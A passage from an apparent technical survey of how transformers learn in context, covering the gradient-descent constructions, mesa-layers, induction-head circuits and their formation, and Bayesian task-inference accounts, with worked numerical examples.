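| After layer 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent on the same two pairs takes $W$ from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and it predicts the same 3, 4.5 and 5.25 for an input of 3. Each step halves the remaining distance to 6. The targets shrink towards zero because they now hold the part of the data the model has not yet fitted.

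The step size is part of the layer's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. For these two pairs, $\eta = 0.4$ would give the answer, 6, in one step, and anything above 0.8 would make the predictions swing further from the answer with each step. If the inputs were three times larger, that limit would fall to about 0.09. A layer built this way would therefore fail on inputs much larger than those it was trained on, as Garg's transformer did. That failure alone is weak evidence that the transformer performs gradient descent, because other procedures can also be tuned to the size of the inputs.

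### Do trained layers find this solution?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples. Each prompt used a new random function, and each example had ten input numbers between −1 and 1 and no noise. They also set up the same layer with the constructed weights and searched for the step size that gave the lowest loss. They tested both layers on 10,000 new tasks.

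The two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their sensitivities (how much the prediction changes when one of the query's numbers changes) also agreed almost perfectly. When a layer's prediction is linear in the query, its sensitivities are the weights of the linear model it has inferred from the prompt, so comparing them covers every possible query.

Two different algorithms might still produce the same linear model on familiar data, so the trained weights were also compared with those constructed to perform gradient descent. The output of a linear layer depends on its weights only through two matrix products, $W_O W_V$ and $W_K^{\top} W_Q$, and multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this scaling, the trained and constructed products looked similar. Averaging the trained and constructed weights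 gave the same loss as either set alone, which would be unlikely if they encoded unrelated procedures.

The losses of the trained layer and gradient descent also rose together when the inputs were larger than in training. When von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer repeatedly, reducing each step to three-quarters of its size, its loss fell just as it does in repeated gradient descent, although training had applied the layer only once.

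The evidence is very strong for a single layer of linear attention, but it weakens as the network becomes more like a language model. With several layers, trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and a modified algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ described them more closely. Networks with softmax attention still matched the construction well, but less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that in-context learning in transformers is, in general, gradient descent on a loss built from the prompt, though they expect their results on linear attention to explain only part of a complicated process.

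A multilayer perceptron placed before the attention layer can transform the inputs so that gradient descent on a linear model of the transformed inputs fits a curve. A transformer of this kind learned sine waves from examples, and its predictions closely matched those of a network whose last layer takes one gradient step.

The other assumption is that each token holds both $x$ and $y$, whereas a normal prompt presents them one after the other. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network with $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens. Its final loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two, and it took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive only to the neighbouring token. The first layer was apparently joining each $x$ to its $y$, which left only the second to take a gradient step. This worked only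 with softmax attention in the first layer.

### Why a gradient step is optimal for one linear layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that the single-layer result is no accident of training. They assumed that the inputs and the weight vector $w$ both come from a standard normal distribution, that the targets include some normally distributed noise, and that the model is one head of linear attention whose only task is to predict the last target. Any weights that reach the lowest possible loss then produce the prediction

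$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

which is one gradient step from zero.

The best predictor for this kind of data is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights and so is less sensitive to noise. Mahankali and colleagues showed that the layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector it infers and the one that ridge regression gives. Matching ridge regression exactly would require inverting a matrix built from all the inputs, which a linear attention layer can't do because it only multiplies and adds. The closest it can get is $\eta \sum y_i x_i$, with $\eta$ chosen to minimise that average squared distance.

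"Optimal" here therefore means the best that this layer can do. Mahankali and colleagues made this clearer by replacing the linear function in the training prompts with a random neural network. The best single layer still took one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, even though the data were no longer linear, which they attributed to the constraints of the architecture. So a gradient step in a one-layer linear model may reveal more about linear attention than about in-context learning. A network with more layers, or with softmax, can implement other algorithms.

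Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, covered inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, this time without noise. A single step size then works badly, because a step small enough for the direction with the most variation is too small for the rest. Preconditioned gradient descent solves this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix $A$, which sets a separate step size for each direction:

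$$w \leftarrow w - A\, \nabla L(w)$$

If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and the prompt contains $n$ examples, the optimal layer takes one such step, with a step size in that direction of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives step sizes of about 0.25 and 1, close to the inverse of each variance. With two examples, it gives about 0.12 and 0.25. The steps are smaller because two examples give little information about the function, and large steps would overfit them. Training builds the adjustments for variance and number of examples into the weights in advance, based on the typical variances and prompt length.

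The same formula shows how little one layer can achieve. When all $d$ directions have variance 1, the error after the best single step is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ on Garg's scale. With 20 input numbers ($d=20$) and 40 examples ($n=40$), this error is 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for Garg's 12-layer transformer on the same problem.

Both theorems describe the lowest point of the loss but do not establish whether training reaches it. Mahankali and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett separately proved that it does for one linear layer under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

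Results for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues restricted the weights so that every layer takes a preconditioned gradient step. Under that restriction, and with symmetric preconditioning matrices, the best two-layer network takes two steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they identified only critical points, where the loss is flat but not necessarily at its minimum. Because the restriction already makes every layer take a gradient step, the two-layer theorem establishes which steps are best but doesn't show that an unrestricted network would take gradient steps.

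### From labelled pairs to next-token prediction

All these experiments trained the network directly on regression, with examples neatly divided into inputs and targets. Language models only predict the next token. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence of vectors. In the simplest case each vector came from the one before:

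$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $W^*$ is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) drawn anew for each sequence, so the network has to infer it from the vectors it has already read.

The sequence has no labels, but each pair of neighbours can serve as an example, with $s_1$ as the input and $s_2$ as its target, then $s_2$ as the input and $s_3$ as its target, and so on. At position $t$ these pairs define a loss

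$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12 \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

for an estimate $\Phi$ of the hidden matrix. If each token holds both the current and the previous vector, a linear attention layer can take a gradient step on $L_t$, by nearly the same construction as before. It does this at every position at once, each time with the pairs that have appeared so far.

The theory predicts that an early layer will bind neighbouring tokens together. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues used linear probes, linear models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. After the first layer of a seven-layer softmax transformer, a probe at position 50 could recover the vector from position 49 almost perfectly, but earlier vectors were much harder to recover. The first layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions, whatever the sequence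 contained.

In a harder version, each vector showed only part of the system's state, so predicting the next one required several past observations. For example, if the state has 15 numbers and each observation has 5, three observations contain enough information. In this version, the probe could recover the four previous vectors. The amount of binding changed with the task, in the direction the theory predicts. Token binding is also the first half of an induction head, but the two accounts differ on what happens next.

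For the later layers, the evidence depends on the network's depth. A single linear attention layer that received ready-made pairs learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, von Oswald and colleagues replaced the 3,200 weights of each head with 16 numbers with almost no loss of performance, which shows that the trained weights have a simple structure. But they found the resulting formula hard to interpret and could not match it exactly to a known algorithm, so they used probes again.

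In their theory for deep networks, successive layers approximate the inverse matrix that least squares requires, instead of only repeating plain gradient steps. A single gradient step then gives the least-squares answer. For the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), this means dividing $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ by $\sum x_i^2 = 5$, which gives $W = 2$ and the prediction 6. Probes recovered the current vector multiplied by such an inverse, and did so better in later layers and with longer contexts. They also recovered the next element of the sequence better in later layers.

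The probe for the next element is weak evidence, because almost any network that refines its prediction from layer to layer would pass it. The probe for the inverse is more specific, but a probe shows only that a quantity can be read from the activations, and the network may not use it. In a talk on the work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) called the probe result he presented cherry-picked and described the whole setting as very much a toy one, not a study of language models.

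Two further results test the computation more directly. As the context grew, the error of three-layer and seven-layer softmax transformers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, which von Oswald and colleagues had tuned for its own best performance and not to imitate the transformers. They also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the vectors were long enough, replacing any layer after the first made little difference, so those layers were behaving almost linearly. The first layer, which binds the tokens, could not be replaced in this way.

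After training on these sequences, the transformers could also do ordinary regression from a list $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$, a format they had never seen. Their predictions were imperfect because the layer that binds neighbouring tokens correctly pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$ but also pairs $y_1$ with $x_2$, which are unrelated. These false examples made the error rise briefly before it fell. Least squares applied to the same overlapping pairs showed the same initial rise. Adding a separator after each pair, and training only the vector that represents it, improved the predictions considerably.

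### A layer with the optimiser built in

If deep transformers spend many layers approaching the least-squares answer, a layer that computes it directly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues built one and called it the mesa-layer. From the keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ up to the current position, it finds the matrix that best maps keys to values, and then applies that matrix to the query:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert v_i - \Phi k_i \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \Phi \rVert^2 \;=\; \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1}$$

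Linear attention applies only the first bracket on the right to its query. The mesa-layer also multiplies by the inverse. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large entries in $\Phi$, as in ridge regression, and training sets its strength. With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, and a query of 3, the layer outputs almost 6 when the penalty is negligible. When $1/\lambda = 1$, it outputs $3 \times 10/6 = 5$.

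At each token, the layer can update the previous inverse with a few multiplications instead of inverting a new matrix from scratch. But each update needs the one before it, so the layer can't process all positions of a training text in parallel as ordinary attention does, which makes training slow on current hardware.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer had a lower error than seven-layer softmax transformers on all three kinds of sequence they tried. The softmax layer can bind the tokens, and the mesa-layer can solve the regression. As ordinary transformers became deeper, their error moved towards that of the two-layer network, which the researchers take as further support for their account. The support is limited, because any good predictor of simple linear sequences has to approach the least-squares answer, whatever method it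 uses. The researchers' results on language were preliminary.

The mesa-layer solves an optimisation problem because its designers built the solver into it, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to learn one in training. Training still determines the mesa-layer's keys and values, and therefore which problem the layer solves. MesaNet, a 2025 successor, also has a built-in optimiser.

### Noisy sequences with a hidden state

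The proofs of Mahankali and Ahn assume that the examples in a prompt are independent, but in a sequence each element depends on everything before it. *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers* (Vladarean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) extends the optimality result to one such case, in which a hidden state evolves according to a linear rule with noise and the network receives a single noisy number, $y_t$, at each step. In earlier experiments, a transformer of the GPT-2 type predicted such sequences about as well as the Kalman filter, the optimal method when the system's rule is known, although the transformer had only the context to work from.

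Vladarean and colleagues studied a single layer of linear attention that predicts the last number in a sequence. Each token holds a short window of past numbers and the number that followed. They proved that when the window holds one number, the best layer takes one step of gradient descent on the loss for predicting each number from the one before. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed, that the state of the system generating the sequence does not grow without limit, and that each rule the system might follow is as likely as the same rule with its sign reversed.

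With a window of one, however, the inner model has a single weight, so the gradient has only one possible direction. More sophisticated methods then reduce to plain gradient descent, as Vladarean and colleagues point out, so the theorem is equally consistent with all of them. For windows of two or more, they have no proof, and the layers they trained did not perform plain gradient descent. The layers' weights corresponded more closely to two steps of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which uses the previous directions to choose each new one, plus a correction term. For windows of four, the main direction in the layer's computation and the corresponding direction in that method had a cosine similarity of 0.88 in one setting and 0.93 in another, where 1 means identical directions. Vladarean and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary.

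## The view that induction heads produce in-context learning

Like von Oswald's sequence models, induction heads depend on binding neighbouring tokens together, but they use this to copy earlier text instead of solving a regression problem. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most of the in-context learning in large language models, as measured by the in-context score. Their evidence is strong for very small models. For large models, the proposal depends on the same heads also matching text that is similar but not identical.

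### The circuit on six tokens

In the sequence "fox jar elm fox jar elm", a model can predict the second "jar" from the earlier "fox jar", but not from general knowledge of English. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction.

The first is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous position and writes that position's token into the residual stream, separately from the current token. Position 2 then holds both its own token, "jar", and the token before it, "fox".

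| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Induction head attends to | Token it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | none | | |
| 2 | jar | fox | | |
| 3 | elm | jar | | |
| 4 | fox | elm | position 2 | jar |
| 5 | jar | fox | position 3 | elm |
| 6 | elm | jar | position 4 | fox |

The second head, the induction head, computes its query from the current token and its keys from the records. At position 4 the query represents "fox", and of the positions read so far only position 2 has "fox" in its record, so the head attends there. It computes its value from the token at position 2, "jar", and its output raises the logit of "jar", the score that the final softmax turns into a probability. Neither head stores the pair "fox jar" in its weights, so the circuit works for any two tokens.

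An induction head has to score the matching position well above the others, and the gap must be larger in longer contexts. If the matching position scores 6 and every other position scores 0, softmax gives the match 99% of the attention among four positions, but only 29% among a thousand.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. In the first layer, the vectors at positions 4 and 2 contain only "fox" and "jar", so changing the first token to "owl" would not change the score between them, even though "jar" would no longer be the right continuation. The score can depend on the first token only after another head has written that token into position 2. A single layer could in principle perform the same task, but Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note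 that its vectors would have to be exponentially longer.

The two steps work differently in some models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous "fox" and copies its *position* into the current vector. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### Recognising an induction head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because different circuits can behave alike. The tokens are random so that ordinary knowledge of language can't help predict them. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying).

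The prefix-matching score is the average attention that the head gives to the right place. In the version that Aoyama and colleagues use, a random sequence of $n$ tokens appears twice, and

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In the example above $n = 3$, and the score averages the attention from position 4 to 2, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 4. A perfect head scores 1. With sequences of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

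To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues apply the model's final linear map directly to the head's output and see which logits rise. A score of 1 means that only the attended token's logit rises, and −1 means that only other tokens' logits do. This skips the layers in between, so it can miss effects the head has through them. A head can also score high on one of the two measures and low on the other. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its probability, so they don't count as induction heads.

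### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, some with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and some with attention layers only, and each had 200 snapshots over about 10 billion tokens of training. The large ones had from 13 million to 13 billion weights, with 14 or 15 snapshots each.

The first of their six arguments is about timing. The in-context score jumps in a narrow window, which they put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens overall and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models. For large models this is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appear in the same window. The loss curve also has a visible bump there, the only stretch of training when the loss starts to fall faster instead of slower. One-layer models show none of these changes.

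The predictions change as copying would change them. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model was much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, after it had passed through the window. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement would not explain that mistake.

Still, two things can happen together because a third causes both. Perhaps the window is when a network first learns to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other, unknown mechanisms. The second argument is an experiment that bears on this. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key also contains some of the key before it:

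$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $s$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at position 2 now contains some of "fox", so one head can find the match without a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the jump in the score, one-layer models with this change should also show the jump, and they did. In two-layer models, the jump came earlier than it did without the change.

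The altered models and their controls had the same data and training schedule, so the schedule can't explain the difference. An altered one-layer model still can't combine heads across layers, which makes the shared cause much less plausible for models of that size. In a large model, though, other combinations of heads could also contribute.

### Removing the heads and reading their weights

The third argument, from ablation, is the strongest. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model twice on the same text. They recorded every head's attention pattern in the first run, then set one head's output to zero in the second while holding the other heads' patterns fixed. This isolates what a head adds to the prediction. However, removing a previous-token head leaves the induction head attending to the right place, so the method doesn't measure the previous-token head's role in guiding it.

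In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context score came from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. The small models with MLPs gave similar results, with some oddities. In the six-layer model, for example, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score. Results for models with MLPs are also harder to interpret, because an MLP can respond to a missing input in ways that have little to do with the head's real contribution. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the large models. A larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than the model's size.

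Their fifth argument starts from the weights. Elhage and colleagues had already traced the circuit through the weights of a two-layer attention-only model. Multiplying the matrices along the path through both heads gives one matrix that shows how strongly each token matches each recorded token. Its eigenvalues are mostly positive, which here means that tokens tend to match themselves. The matrix from the attended token to the logits also has mostly positive eigenvalues, so attending to "jar" raises the logit for "jar".

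From this analysis, one can predict without running the model that induction heads will help more as a text gets longer, because there is more earlier text to match. This shows that they contribute to in-context learning, but not how much. In the two-layer model, the only alternative explanation was simple copying heads, which repeat earlier tokens without checking what came before them. That explanation is implausible because one-layer models also have copying heads and barely learn in context.

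### From exact copying to fuzzy matching

An exact induction head can't solve the foo-and-bar prompt. The prompt ends with an arrow, and "bar" follows three of the earlier arrows while "foo" follows the other three, so a head that matches only the arrow supports both labels equally. To favour "bar", the head has to match the last complaint with the earlier complaints, even though they share almost no words.

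Olsson and colleagues write the more general rule as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* is similar to A and B\* is similar to B. Exact copying is the special case where A\* = A and B\* = B. The claim about large models depends on the general rule, because exact copying is only a small part of what those models do with a prompt.

The same two heads could in principle carry it out. Suppose that earlier layers have written something that stands for "complaint" into the residual stream at each arrow that follows one. The previous-token head copies this into the next position, where the label is. At the final arrow the induction head's query contains "complaint" too, so it matches best at the labels that followed complaints. In general, if $t_j$ is the label at position $j$ and $A_j$ is the text before it, the head's support for a label $B$ is

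$$\frac{\sum_{j:\,t_j = B} \exp\big(\text{sim}(A, A_j)\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\text{sim}(A, A_j)\big)}$$

where sim is the similarity that the queries and keys measure. If the similarity is 3 for the three complaints and 1 for the three compliments, "bar" gets 88% of the support. This is a weighted form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which answers a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. (Without the softmax, the sum has the same form as a gradient step in von Oswald's construction.)

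The copying can also be inexact. In translation, the word after the matching English word is also English, but the output should be French. If the residual stream represents that next word and its French translation in nearly the same way, the head can copy their shared meaning, and later layers can produce the French word.

The fourth argument consists of examples. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues picked three heads with high prefix-matching scores on random tokens and looked at what else those heads did.

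| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | Behaviour on structured text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names and whole sentences |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word to translate next, across English, French and German |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to earlier lines of the same category |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the third head on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the right positions, compared with about 25% if it had attended equally to all the earlier numbers. At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and largely ignored "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to another category.

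These examples are hand-picked, and the translation head's copying score is low for an induction head. This is probably because later layers still have to process its output, in which case the head is only one part of the translation mechanism. Olsson and colleagues say they could not prove mechanistically that induction heads do fuzzy matching in general.

A replication published with the paper shows that even small models do more than exact matching. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took two-layer attention-only models and replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, this recovered 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The remaining quarter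 must come from attention that these rules don't describe, some of which may be fuzzy matching.

The claim also relies on fuzzy matching, which the definition of an induction head does not measure. Heads are identified by how well they copy random tokens, so two heads with identical scores could differ completely in how much fuzzy matching they do on real text. A head that matched only by meaning would not count as an induction head.

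### How strong the evidence is

The sixth argument extends the others from small models to large ones. Large models go through the same abrupt change, end up with about the same in-context score, and form induction heads at the same time. If large models used a different mechanism, one might expect these measurements to show some sign of it. But a larger model has many more heads, so other combinations of heads might form during the same window without visibly changing the measurements.

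Olsson and colleagues graded each argument themselves. Every row of the table except the last concerns the claim that induction heads produce *most* in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the abrupt change | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Altered architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
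| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | none |
| Examples of abstract matching | none | none | Plausibility |
| Reading the weights | Weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Continuity from small to large | none | none | Analogy |
| Overall, for "most" | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
| Overall, for "some" | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

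"Medium" seems too high a rating for the large models. It rests mainly on timing, and the snapshots of those models were taken at doubling intervals, so very few fall inside the window. Olsson and colleagues also point out that the timing is stronger evidence about the window than about a finished model, because the mechanism could change later while the score stays steady. Researchers have since ablated induction heads in larger language models, with results less favourable to the strong claim.

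### How the circuit forms

Each half of the circuit seems useless without the other, because a record of the previous token doesn't help until some head reads it, and that head has nothing to read until the record exists. This would explain why the loss drops suddenly after a long wait, but not how training begins to build the circuit.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on synthetic data and held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see how the rest of the network developed without them. They identified three sub-circuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change.

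Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, also arrived at three parts, by mathematics. Their network reads $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again, whose label it has to give. They simplified a two-layer attention-only transformer and started all its weights at zero. They proved that training can then move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these ended up large, and together they form an induction head. Training those three alone gave almost the same loss curve. The three parts appear in a fixed order:

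1. The output connection comes first. Before training, both layers attend evenly to everything, so the second layer returns an average of the whole context. The right label is somewhere in that average, with a share that shrinks as $1/N$. Passing it on lowers the loss slightly, and the connection forms in a time proportional to $N$.
2. The matching step in the second layer comes next. Even an untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of which item goes with which label, because no position can attend to later ones. The second label, at position 4, gives the second item a weight of 1/4. The third label, at position 6, gives it only 1/6, and the first label can't see it. The second layer learns to match on this trace, but the trace is so weak that the step takes a time proportional to $N^2$.
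3. The previous-token step in the first layer comes last. With the other two parts in place, sharper attention there pays off at once, so it forms quickly.

The total time therefore grows as $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long. Learning can get started because the first layer is slightly useful before it has learned anything. The proof of the timing assumes that only these three weights can change, that the inputs are at right angles to one another, and that the question is always about the last pair. A language model meets none of these conditions, but the order of events and the reasons for it could well be the same in one.

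In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied only the previous-token half. They trained a single attention layer to output the token before each position and varied the number of training sequences. With softmax attention, the loss dropped suddenly at around 300 sequences. In their theory, attention spread evenly and attention to the previous token are separate optima, and which one is better changes at that point. With linear attention, the pattern sharpened gradually, so some of the abruptness may come from the softmax. Their threshold is in the amount of data and not in training time, like the one that Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, report for heads that track grammar in BERT, an older language model.

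Whether the circuit forms depends on the text. If the probabilities of what follows each token are fixed, the weights can store them and the context adds little. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a set-up in which Bietti and colleagues added trigger tokens that always have the same successor within a sequence, much as "Kedavra" follows "Avada" in a Harry Potter book. With these tokens added, two-layer transformers learn the circuit.

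Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition induction heads need to form. They trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of real web pages, varying its *frequency* (the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the context) and *reliability* (how often such a token has the same successor as before). Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed once reliability reached 0.3, but at a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, even when frequency was 0.9. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produces induction heads, while text with these values swapped does not, even though both contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because in the swapped text a head that copies the old successor is wrong nine times out of ten.

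Aoyama and colleagues could also predict when the heads form in ordinary text. If $B$ is the number of texts per training update and $C$ is the length of each in tokens, the number of updates is about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. With 16 texts per update, going from 256 to 1,024 tokens per text cuts the number of updates before the change from about 6,600 to 2,800. Each update is four times as large, so the number of tokens rises from about 27 million to 46 million. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on texts of 8,192 tokens, with about a million tokens per update. The formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens for these settings, but they saw the change at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the difference may arise because their texts were longer than any used to derive the formula and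 because the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

In this formula, a longer context makes induction heads form after fewer updates, whereas in the proof by Muşat and colleagues it delays them. In the proof, a longer context only adds pairs that the network has to ignore. In natural text, it also adds tokens to each update and makes repeated pairs more common, and these effects seem to outweigh the added difficulty. Aoyama and colleagues found that natural text produced no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, but Tom Lieberum reported in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues that four tokens were enough on synthetic data.

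## The view that the model infers which task it faces

Gradient steps and induction heads are proposals about the procedure a network follows. The fourth account, in which the model infers which known task it faces, concerns the prediction that results. If $\tau$ stands for a task, the prediction is an average over tasks, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \text{prompt})\; p(y \mid \tau, \text{prompt}), \qquad p(\tau \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\tau)\, p(\text{prompt} \mid \tau)$$

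The second formula is Bayes' rule. The prior, $p(\tau)$, is how common task $\tau$ was in training, and $p(\text{prompt} \mid \tau)$ is how probable the prompt would be if $\tau$ were the task. The resulting weights, $p(\tau \mid \text{prompt})$, are called the posterior.

Suppose a model has learned two ways of labelling film reviews. The normal task labels praise "positive", and the flipped task labels it "negative". The normal task has a prior probability of 0.95 and the flipped task 0.05. Each demonstration follows its task's rule with probability 0.9, since real text contains mistakes. If the prompt shows a glowing review labelled "negative", that label has probability 0.9 under the flipped task and 0.1 under the normal one. The odds of the flipped task therefore rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 0.32. A second such demonstration raises the odds to 81:19, a probability of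 0.81.

| Flipped demonstrations | Probability of the flipped task | Probability that the next label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The last column is the average in the formula. After two demonstrations it is $0.81 \times 0.9 + 0.19 \times 0.1 \approx 0.75$.

On this view, a model that learned two rules for labelling reviews during training improves with each demonstration because the demonstrations are evidence of which rule applies. It could never pick up a third rule from the prompt, such as labelling reviews by their length. That rule has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so its probability stays at zero whatever the demonstrations are. This limit is the biggest difference between this view and the idea that the network contains a general learning algorithm.

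### Why training leads towards the average

Training pushes a network towards this average even if the network has no notion of tasks or of Bayes' rule. If 95% of the training sequences follow the normal rule and 5% the flipped one, then among sequences that start with two flipped demonstrations, the next label is also flipped in about 75%. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the best probability for a flipped label after two flipped demonstrations is 0.75, which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

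Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) made this argument in general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They applied it to memory-based meta-learning, which includes Hochreiter's networks and RL². Training only fits the network to sampled outcomes, as in ordinary regression, but the network learns to weigh tasks through the way its memory changes from step to step. The memory has to hold only sufficient statistics, the quantities that capture all the information the history gives about the task. In the review example, the number of flipped demonstrations minus the number of normal ones is enough.

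The expected payoff $(w+1)/(m+2)$ in the two-armed bandit is also an average of this kind, taken over all the payoff probabilities an arm might have. The best policy for RL² uses this expected payoff to choose actions.

The argument applies to a network that reaches the lowest possible loss on its training tasks. Real networks are limited in size and training time, and may miss that optimum in a systematic way.

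### Hidden concepts in ordinary text

Text doesn't come divided into tasks, so *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes instead that each document has a hidden *concept*. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits this paper with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, though Ortega and colleagues had made the same point about meta-learning in 2019.

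They model a document as the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves through a series of unobserved states and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. For instance, a short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such a document over several sentences, a network must work out its concept, so next-token training rewards it for doing so.

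The model can then use the same ability on a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was". But a prompt that strings together separate examples is a very improbable document, since a biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the standard theorem about Bayesian inference with growing data doesn't cover it.

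Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can work anyway. Call the right concept $\theta^*$ and a rival $\theta$. After $n$ examples, the weight of the rival relative to the right concept has changed by the factor

$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

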